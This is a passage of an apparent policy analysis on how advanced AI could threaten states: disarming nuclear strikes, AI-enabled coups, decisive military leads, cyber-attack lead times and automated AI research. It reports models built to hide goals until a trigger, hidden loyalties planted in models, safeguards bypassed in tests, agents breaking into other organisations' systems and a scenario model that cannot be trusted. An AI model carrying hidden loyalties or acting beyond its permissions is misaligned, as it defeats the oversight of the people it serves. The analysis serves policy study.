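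Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that a country with a large lead in AI might manage a combination of these by the mid-2030s. It would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and missile silos before the victim could react to its warning systems, then intercept any missiles that survived. Its leaders would also have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost rather than physics has prevented such an attack, and that AI could cut the cost by doing most of the engineering.

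The attacker's main difficulty is that it needs almost total success. If it has a probability *p* of destroying each submarine, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all *n* of them is *pⁿ*. For ten submarines:

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 65% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |
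| 99.5% | 95% | 5% |

One survivor matters a great deal, because a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

Real outcomes would not be independent. Suppose an attacker relies on one new sensor that has a 90% chance of working against every submarine and a 10% chance of working against none. Its chance of destroying all ten submarines is then 90% instead of 35%, but if the sensor fails, all ten survive. The attacker could also wait until it has all ten in view, which would happen about 11% of the time if it can follow each submarine 80% of the time. The defender can respond by sending more submarines to sea in a crisis.

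The number of submarines matters too. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear weapons and normally has one of its four on patrol. An attacker that could hit the other three in port would have to find only one at sea.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI might find them by combining weak signals from many sources, such as sonar, the slight magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and the faint surface wake of a moving submarine. Pimpale proposes large groups of radar satellites to look for wakes, and laser satellites that could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. The satellites would give only brief sightings, so underwater drones would then have to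 follow each submarine.

Winter-Levy doubts that this would work across a whole ocean. Underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. Russian and Chinese submarines mostly stay near home, where their navies can sabotage an enemy's sensors. A navy can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. The US Navy did have a temporary advantage from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then it never came close to being able to destroy them all.

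Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges and netting. AI suits this search better, since it can compare satellite images with the many published photographs of these trucks. But even after a truck is found, it can drive away while the attacker's missile is in flight. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after a 30-minute flight, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys trucks across 30 square kilometres, the attacker needs more than 90 warheads for that one truck. If the flight takes ten minutes, the attacker needs about ten warheads.

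Those figures are too high if the truck has to stay on roads, or if satellites can follow it and correct the missile's aim. But they still show why cheap countermeasures work so well. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area to attack, and adding nine convincing decoys for each real truck multiplies the number of targets by ten. The defender can do all this without AI as good as the attacker's. Radar satellites can detect trucks through cloud and darkness, which traditionally helped hide them, but in a crisis the defender could shoot some of the satellites down.

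*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) identifies the same difficulty for autonomous systems in general. They would have to locate and track all of a country's mobile nuclear weapons fast enough for an attack. A demonstration that AI can follow one truck, or one submarine for a week, would therefore not prove that a disarming strike was possible.

### Disrupting command systems

An attacker could try to block the order to retaliate instead of destroying the weapons. The United States uses more than 150 systems to detect an attack, reach a decision and send orders. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. AI makes little difference to these bunkers, because they are hard to destroy even when the attacker knows where they are.

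Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help here, and the hardest for outsiders to assess. Delaying the victim's launch even briefly might give the attacker time to destroy the missiles first. But nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world, and they use several kinds of equipment so that one flaw can't disable everything. An attacker would have to stay inside them undetected for a long time, and discovery could start a war. The attacker could test its attack only on a copy, built from whatever it had learned about the real network.

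Some countries have also arranged to retaliate without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites a 2019 proposal by Lowther and McGiffin for an American AI system with a similar purpose. Such a system would make an attack on the leadership much less useful, but it could also start a war by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

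### Intercepting what survives

With good missile defence, an attacker could fail to destroy a few of its target's weapons and still stop them from getting through. Such a defence is very hard to build because warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, arrive within 30 minutes and are accompanied by decoys. If a surviving submarine launched 100 warheads and the defence had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all would be only 37%. To raise that to 95%, the defence would need a 99.95% chance of stopping each warhead.

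Firing several interceptors at each warhead improves the chance of hitting it. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, and the outcomes are independent, four fired at the same warhead will all miss only once in 10,000 attempts. The defence would then need 400 interceptors for 100 warheads, or 4,000 if each warhead came with nine decoys that looked the same. But the interceptors may all fail for the same reason, such as steering towards the decoys, and then firing more would help little.

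Pimpale's argument depends on cost. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. It would lose that advantage if each missile released decoys and the defender had to fire four interceptors at each of ten objects, because stopping one $1 million missile would then cost $4 million. Interceptors already in orbit could avoid this by hitting missiles before they release their decoys, but most of them would be over the wrong part of the world at any given moment.

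AI also probably couldn't cut costs tenfold by replacing engineers and office staff alone. Pimpale examined two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up about 50–70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. He also expects components to become cheaper, since much of the price of a specialised part pays for design and testing. That is plausible, but the companies' accounts don't show by how much.

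The victim could also avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles, and a desperate state might smuggle a bomb into an enemy's port.

### How sure could the attacker be?

Suppose an AI estimated a 95% chance each of destroying all the submarines, all the mobile launchers and all the silos. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying everything would be about 86%. A president would also have to decide whether to trust the estimate, which nobody could test without starting the war. If the president thought there was an 80% chance that the AI was right, and that the attack would fail if it was wrong, the overall chance would fall to 69%.

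James Fearon similarly argues, in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that AGI will provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence, because the tasks are too complex, testing is impossible and the defender has too many ways to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concedes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. AI could even make the attacker less certain. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI may improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine", which would help the defender hide.

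These arguments are strongest in peacetime. A leader who expects to be attacked anyway may accept a 69% chance of success because waiting looks even worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a state's mere belief that a rival can locate its weapons could undermine deterrence. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, also stresses the danger of leaders' beliefs.

On balance, the sceptics are more convincing when a state has a large, varied arsenal and years to adapt. Their case is weaker when a state has only a handful of submarines or missiles. Lalwani accepts that a very rapid advance in AI could change the assessment even for a large arsenal, because the sceptics' case depends on the defender having time to respond.

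### Seizing power from within

Nuclear weapons don't protect a state from its own leaders. A coup can leave the borders and the army intact, but the state's lawful institutions can no longer defend themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group or even one person could use AI to take power in an established democracy. It names the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try. The AI it describes would surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber attack, and could control robots able to replace soldiers.

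Even dictators currently depend on people who might refuse an order. AI could remove that check in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers with machines that obeyed him even when his orders were illegal. The head of an AI company could have his AI engineers build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until some of them controlled military equipment. A few people could also keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to design weapons, take over an army's robots by hacking, or plan a gradual takeover through legal loopholes. The plotters might not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

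Researchers have already made models that hide a goal until a particular trigger appears, so a concealed loyalty is technically conceivable. But Forethought says all these dangers depend on AI far more advanced than today's. The least plausible step is getting machines into positions where they control enough force. An army would have to give them that control without noticing whom they really obeyed, or the plotters would have to build a rival force in secret. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup.

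The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how hard it is to decide who should control such systems. A model that refused illegal orders could protect a country from its president, but a company that decides what its models refuse could also make them loyal to itself.

Weaker AI could still help a leader who already holds office. A system that read every citizen's messages might identify opponents before they organised, without having to outthink the best human strategists. Soldiers have overthrown governments in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2020 without AI. In countries where a few hundred troops can already decide who rules, slightly better surveillance or planning might be enough to threaten the state.

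### A lead too large to resist

In 2011 Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong argued that AI weapons alone would not greatly upset the balance between leading militaries, because a country slightly behind in drones could defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They thought the real danger was an intelligence explosion that greatly accelerated all military research. A rival only a few months behind might then be many generations of weapons behind. They thought a gap of that size was much more likely than any single new generation of weapons to let the leader disarm its nuclear rivals safely.

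Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the same case more confidently in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compares the advantage from superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. He argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be just as decisive. He expects such a lead to overcome nuclear deterrence too, with better sensors, mouse-sized drones that sabotage weapons, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

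Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is much better evidence about states without them than about states that have them. Stephen Biddle's work suggests that technology may not fully explain the result even in that war. Aschenbrenner also cites the defence of Israel in 2024, when defenders intercepted nearly all of about 300 Iranian missiles and drones. Defending a small country against such an attack is far easier than defending the United States against hundreds of nuclear warheads from another continent.

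In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require a sudden leap. He thinks the most powerful country has several times been strong enough to conquer the world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years would be worth about as much as 30 years was then. A project could build that lead by using everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

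One objection is that no country in the history Kokotajlo cites stayed that far ahead. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaking abroad. He replies that a few AI projects may keep secrets better than a whole economy, and that the Soviet Union needed four more years to build an atomic bomb even with spies inside the American project. But in 2026 a competitor matched Mythos Preview's first results within weeks, and American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying capabilities from public models.

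A country would also have to turn its lead in research into a lead in equipment. If AI made research 30 times faster but construction only three times faster, a country one year ahead would have 30 years' worth of new designs but only three years' worth of new ships, satellites and factories. New software could narrow that gap, since an army can install it on equipment it already has. But a disarming strike on a nuclear power would probably require a lot of new hardware.

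In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the belief in a decisive lead the "dominance doctrine". Its holders expect automated AI research to widen the leader's advantage until rivals can't catch up, and expect the leader to use that advantage to build weapons that easily disable them. Holders of the rival "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone such weapons. The two groups also disagree about how fast AI will progress. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive lead would require an extremely rapid leap in military capability and a way round nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or interfere in time.

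Mitre's testimony allows for both a wonder weapon and a broader shift in military power, but treats them as separate problems. A wonder weapon would reward whoever had it first, while in past shifts in military power, he says, adopting a technology well mattered more than inventing it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, accordingly want the United States to invest in resilience and in ways to counter an enemy's new weapons, instead of relying on reaching AGI first for its security.

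A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI adds that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, whoever builds it first will not rule the world. This holds for rule by force, though the winner could still gain great economic influence. A decisive advantage over everyone would also require disarming every nuclear power at about the same time, since an attack on one would warn the rest. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* accepts this requirement.

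The argument from acceleration is therefore plausible, but it requires research to speed up enormously, the work to stay secret, and industry to build the results before rivals copy or sabotage them. A state without nuclear protection could be threatened with far less. A lead of a few years in drones, targeting and production could decide a war against it, as smaller leads have decided wars before.

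### What each route requires

The four intermediate capabilities matter to different degrees on each route. The table gives the level of each capability an attacker would need against a well-defended nuclear power or, for a coup, in a stable democracy.

| Route | Cyber attack | Intelligence analysis | Military planning | Automated manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down services | Lasting damage to hundreds of different systems at once | Expert knowledge of each target | Coordination with an invasion | Not essential |
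| Disarming a nuclear power | Disruption of isolated command networks on the first attempt | Almost continuous tracking of every submarine and launcher, despite decoys | Strikes timed to within minutes | Cheap sensors and interceptors in very large numbers |
| Seizing power from within | Control of military machines, or hidden loyalties that inspectors miss | Surveillance of officials and opponents | Better than the best human strategists | Robots able to replace soldiers, if people refuse to obey |
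| An overwhelming lead | Helpful, and decisive only with other weapons | Helpful, especially for finding hidden forces | Campaign plans that use unfamiliar weapons well | Very fast conversion of factories, or a self-expanding industrial base |

An overwhelming lead would also require AI that automated AI research, or military research more generally. Without such AI, rivals would probably have time to copy each advance.

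The requirements are much lower against a small state without nuclear protection. An attacker that already had a stronger army might need only AI that could disrupt a poorly defended power grid for a few days, pick out targets from drone video and satellite images, and help military staff plan a short campaign. Ordinary factories could supply the drones. The plan could contain mistakes, because a stronger army can recover from errors that would be fatal in an attack on a nuclear power.

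## How long before that point would each milestone appear?

A milestone gives a small state less warning than a nuclear power, because less capable AI can threaten a small state. Cyber attack is the only one of the four capabilities with regular published measurements of progress, so it is the best place to start an estimate.

### Estimating the lead time for cyber attack

Suppose a capability doubles every *D* months, and a threat to a state needs *k* times the level that an agency has just noticed. The lead time *L*, in months, is:

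*L* = *D* × log₂(*k*)

The simulated network attack that Mythos Preview completed in April 2026 would take a human expert about 20 hours. If threatening a state needs an operation that would take the same expert 2,000 hours, or about a working year, then *k* is 100, and reaching it takes 6.6 doublings.

*D* has three candidate values. AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. It calculated 4 months from METR's results on software tasks, if Mythos Preview is included.

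| Lead time in months | *D* = 4 | *D* = 4.7 | *D* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 10 | 13 | 16 | 27 |
| *k* = 100 | 27 | 31 | 53 |
| *k* = 1,000 | 40 | 47 | 80 |

Counting from April 2026, the middle row gives dates between July 2028 and September 2030.

The value of 100 for *k* is an assumption that no test supports. The 2,000 hours must also form one connected operation, in which later steps depend on what the attacker learned earlier. A hundred separate 20-hour attacks would not count, because an attacker could already run those in parallel with enough copies of a current model.

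The formula leaves out how the attacker gets into an isolated network, whether a break-in causes physical damage that lasts, and what defenders repair in the meantime. Repairs are the easiest of these to add. If defenders improve their systems so that the ability an attacker needs doubles every *R* months, the lead time becomes:

*L* = log₂(*k*) / (1/*D* − 1/*R*)

If *D* is 4.7 months and *R* is 12 months, the 31 months become 51. If *R* is shorter than or equal to *D*, the attacker never catches up. Nobody has measured *R*, and it probably differs greatly between a browser maker and a water company.

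An error in *k* changes the estimate less than an error in *D*. Making *k* ten times larger adds 13 to 27 months, while doubling *D* doubles the estimate. AISI's figures for *D* come from tasks that take an expert at most 12 hours, so the example extends the trend to operations more than 160 times as long. AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The starting point also overstates what the model can do reliably, since Mythos Preview completed the network attack in only 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the doubling times refer to tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

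AISI has already underestimated AI progress once. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardened range. A model solved it the first time AISI used the range. The range had taken five months to build, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' task horizon doubles in less time than that. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that the acceleration will slow, so the 8-month column looks out of date.

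In its *Cyber chief* announcement, Britain's cyber defence agency, the NCSC, says it expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the agency expects repeated attacks, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. Two years is a little shorter than the 27 to 31 months in the example, as it should be, because an attack on a power company can do serious harm without endangering the state.

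### Time lost before anyone acts

Part of any lead time passes before governments decide anything. President Trump signed his executive order 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the Five Eyes agencies issued their warning 76 days after the announcement. The deadline for a classified method of measuring new models' hacking ability came at 116 days. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 31% in 56 days, 45% in 76 days and 75% in 116 days.

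Most delays will probably be longer than these, because Anthropic itself briefed the officials, who already understood hacking. In the Australian Medicare case, at least ten weeks passed before the government knew that an AI agent had got in.

Decisions also take time to have an effect. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it had not become law by the start of December, almost eight months after the Mythos announcement. Replacing old equipment takes even longer. If a hospital needed five years to replace its systems, even the 53-month estimate would leave it too little time.

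### How soon others catch up

The first company to build a dangerous model may restrict access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Attackers without access then have to wait for another developer to release a comparable one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats this delay as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models.

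AISI measures the delay by matching an open-weight model to an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between their releases. It gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On the longer cyber ranges, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Leading open-weight models therefore trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure rests on better evidence, because AISI has many more short tasks than ranges.

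Other estimates are broadly similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lag in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, gives a longer lag for hacking alone, based on Zhipu's later GLM-5.3. The lag also varies between models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but remained far behind the leading American models and couldn't carry out the hardest attacks.

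AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview's jump. GLM-5.3 provided an early test. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in showing that freely available models are dangerous. Barry's estimate is a little more cautious. It puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models, which would put it level with those just before Mythos Preview. On either account, Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of only about half a year.

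GPT-6 Astra's abilities could spread on a similar schedule. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects open models with comparable hacking skills during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

For an agency worried about attackers who depend on open models, the lag adds to the lead time. In the example with a 4.7-month doubling time, 31 months minus 2.5 months for the Five Eyes warning, plus a lag of 4 to 7 months, gives about 33 to 36 months. The lag adds no time if the danger comes from the first developer, a government with access to its model, or a spy who has stolen the weights, because none of them would have to wait for an open model.

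Lower prices could increase the number of later attackers. AISI estimates that a long attempt at its corporate range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models it resembled. As more people get the capability, its use also becomes harder to trace to AI without a developer's logs.

### Comparing the four milestones

The other three capabilities have no published doubling time, so their dates depend on judgement. The following table assumes two date ranges for the threat itself. For a small state without nuclear protection, the range is 2027 to 2030, from the shortest estimate for *k* = 10 to the longest for *k* = 100. The early end is plausible because a stronger neighbour might need less than a 2,000-hour cyber operation to defeat such a state. For a well-defended nuclear power, the range is 2032 to 2040, around Pimpale's estimate of the mid-2030s for a disarming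 strike, though many specialists doubt that AI could achieve one at all.

Each lead time is the difference between two whole years, and "none" means that the threat could come first. The lead times are based on the assumption that AI research continues at roughly its 2026 pace.

| Milestone, in likely order | State in late 2026 | Who can see it | Likely date | Lead time, small state | Lead time, nuclear power | Confidence |
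|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over a hardened network unaided | Done in simulation, with nobody defending | Developers, government testers, some victims | 2026 | 1–4 years | 6–14 years | High that it came first, low on the lead times |
| AI reads everything a service collects and analyses it like an expert | Partly shown on public data | The agency that owns it | 2027–2029 | None to 3 years | 3–13 years | Low |
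| An AI campaign plan beats an expert staff's in independent tests | Shown only for small tactical problems | The general staff that runs the test | 2028–2031 | None to 2 years | 1–12 years | Low |
| Robots and factories multiply with little human labour | No country has this | Anyone with satellites and trade data | 2032–2040 | None | None to 8 years | Moderate that it comes last |

Intelligence analysis comes second, mainly because models have already done some of the linking work cheaply in experiments. Military planning might come before it, and a general staff could reach that milestone without realising it because there is no public test for it. Automated manufacturing comes last because even China's stock of industrial robots takes more than four years to double.

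The milestones below the first are of little help to a small state, because its enemy could attack without reaching them. A nuclear power has more time, and a rival preparing to disarm it would probably have to build many sensors and interceptors, which other states could see. But a nuclear power's leaders could misjudge a slow build-up. The range of 2032 to 2040 also depends heavily on the research not speeding up.

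### When AI does the research

AI systems that did AI research and engineering could shorten every interval in the table. From outside, the change might look like ordinary software work, because AI companies' staff already write code and run experiments in data centres, and models that took over would run the same kinds of job there.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, call the speed-up of AI research by AI the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They think the leading companies can track it best, and that outsiders who tried to infer it from indirect signs would do so far less reliably. Individual companies may not want to measure it or share the results, for fear of regulation or of helping competitors. The study suggests that governments reconsider any plans based on slow progress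 once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or can finish software projects of several weeks alone. (Language models did most of the study's drafting, under the direction of RAND researchers who checked and revised the text.)

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to study.

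Anthropic's 26% is halfway to RAND's threshold, though "leading" work may not mean the same as substantially automating it. The companies also measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI's agents still needed human help in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran an outside check by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that writing code is easier to automate than deciding which experiments answer a question. Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no recent acceleration.

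Simple arithmetic helps to explain why heavy use of AI may have changed the overall pace so little. If AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research speeds up by at most:

1 / (1 − *a*)

With 26% of the work automated, the speedup is limited to about 1.35 times. The limit rises to 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so most of the acceleration would come with the last few per cent. An agency that saw only moderate effects as the share rose from 26% to 80% might therefore dismiss automation shortly before its effects became much larger. The formula assumes that the work itself stays the same, but a company could change its methods to use more of what AI does well, or have too few chips to run all the experiments its models generate.

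*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, argues that AI could accelerate research in general. The number of AI systems that developers could run at a given level of ability increases about 25-fold a year, because computing capacity for running models increases 2.5-fold and efficiency 10-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI research effort matches human effort, AI would therefore supply nearly all further growth, and the paper forecasts a century of technological progress in less than a decade. This may overstate the effect where more thinking is a poor substitute for slow experiments, a limit the paper acknowledges in fields such as drug development.

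According to the same paper, governments would not speed up to match. If the last century's technology had arrived ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In the cyber example, progress ten times faster would cut the 31 months to about 95 days. The American government took 56 days to issue its executive order on cyber attack, and its deadline for a classified test would have fallen three weeks after the threat arrived.

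Automated research would bring the software milestones forward most, since physical work would speed up much less. The milestones in cyber operations, intelligence analysis and military planning might therefore arrive very close together, with automated manufacturing lagging behind. Manufacturing, the most visible of the four, would then be of little use as a warning.

At the end of November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was moving towards systems that could build themselves without human control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that he relied on AISI's research, including its finding that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling in less and less time. Hacking tests are a reasonable substitute for direct evidence of progress towards such systems, since hacking and AI research both depend on writing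 and testing code. But these tests and the cyber threshold in the American executive order would both miss a model that its developer had trained only to do AI research.

### Gradual or sudden progress

Writers on AI have argued for years about "takeoff speeds", or whether such a feedback loop would build up gradually or take over suddenly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, about six times the present rate.

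Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds AI with an enormous effect, somebody will build slightly worse AI with a large effect. Many companies compete to find profitable improvements, which leaves few big ones for a single project to discover all at once. If he is right, security agencies will have several years in which AI visibly transforms industry and armed forces, and the four milestones will arrive with time between them.

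Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a much more abrupt change. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. Below a critical point, each reaction causes less than one more on average and the process dies out, but just above that point it grows by itself. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to a primate brain produced a species that could do far more. In a published exchange with Christiano in 2021, he argued that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI out of most of the economy until very late. An agency waiting for economic growth to confirm the danger might then see nothing unusual until it was too late.

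The two men did find one prediction they disagreed on, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2021 Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but he had given it only about twice the probability Christiano did, so it is weak evidence for his view over Christiano's. It also shows that Christiano's view does not guarantee good forecasts of particular milestones.

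The cyber results of 2026 leave open whether AI abilities advance steadily or in jumps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, denies that the latest models made a sudden jump. It cites a roughly correct forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a software-engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. But AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded its earlier trends on hacking tasks. Both can be correct, because they measured different skills and because a score that can't exceed 100% has little room to show a jump.

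Gradual improvement can make a milestone appear suddenly. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 99% it succeeds in 61% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 95%. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, although real agents can often retry a failed step. An agency that tracked AISI's step counts would therefore get earlier warning than one that waited for a model's first complete success.

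To apply the lead-time formula to Yudkowsky's view, suppose AI research speeds itself up so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4.7 months. Reaching 100 times the present level then takes 24 months, instead of 31 at a steady pace. Reaching a million times the present level takes 41 months instead of 94, and no level takes more than 47. Shortages of chips and electricity would break this pattern at some point. Until then, AI might go from being able to threaten a small state to being able to threaten a nuclear power within months. An agency would find it hard to tell the early part of this curve from steady progress, because the second doubling would take only about two weeks less than the first.

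More data may not produce agreement about how fast AI will advance. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same evidence, often reach very different conclusions.

### When governments find out in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to describe a sudden takeoff month by month. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models make its progress on algorithms 50% faster by early 2026.

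In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain briefs the government on a model called Agent-2 in February 2027, and officials are most interested in its hacking skills. China steals the model's weights the same month. By May the president's advisers have seen an early version of its successor and agree that AGI is probably imminent, but they disagree about the implications. In August the White House realizes that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In October an insider leaks a memo warning that the company's newest model, Agent-4, cannot be trusted. Superintelligence follows around December, about ten months after the government's first briefing but only two months after it learns of the most important danger.

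Some of this has happened earlier than in the scenario. Anthropic briefed American officials on Mythos Preview in April 2026, ten months before OpenBrain's meeting, and those officials also concentrated on hacking. Developers have announced such a model more openly than in the scenario, to rival governments as well as their own. No one has publicly reported the theft of a leading model's weights.

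The scenario's claims about research are harder to check. By the formula above, a 50% speed-up would require AI to take over at least a third of the work, and Anthropic reported 26% in August 2026. On that rough comparison, actual progress was behind the scenario, but outsiders can't tell how Anthropic's measure relates to the speed of its research. The steps from May 2027 onwards remain untested.

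The leaked memo may be the part that agencies should take most seriously. If a model misbehaved only while doing research inside the company that built it, no outside victim would complain, and a government might well depend on a leak to find out. A government might not need a leak when a model attacks outsiders, since in 2026 developers disclosed several cases in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

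## Once alarmed, do states restrain AI, take control of it or race for it?

An alarmed government can slow AI development, take charge of it, threaten rivals who get ahead, or try to get ahead itself. The United States responded to Mythos Preview with voluntary testing, a brief ban on foreign users and an effort to use the model against foreign networks. Analysts disagree about which kind of response will prevail as AI becomes more powerful, and most made their arguments before 2026.

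### Will governments take over the leading projects?

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no government would leave a start-up in charge of a technology that could decide a war, and that start-ups couldn't keep their secrets from Chinese spies. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems, to help change minds in Washington. The companies might stay private in name and work for the government as defence contractors do, but a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

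In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig says that a government must have more capacity for violence than any private citizen. He considers superintelligence at least as powerful as violence, so he can't imagine leaving it in the hands of company leaders. He would prefer close collaboration to regulation, and he admits he has no satisfying answer to who would then restrain the government.

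Control could also come in small steps. Officials might first ask a company to keep them informed, then turn to export law if it refused. State control could reduce the number of independent projects, and with it the chance that one would lose control of its AI or let a dangerous customer use it. But it would also concentrate power, and it could turn commercial competition into a race between hostile governments. Governments have had mixed success limiting the spread of earlier technologies. They greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, slowed that of missiles somewhat and failed to contain strong encryption.

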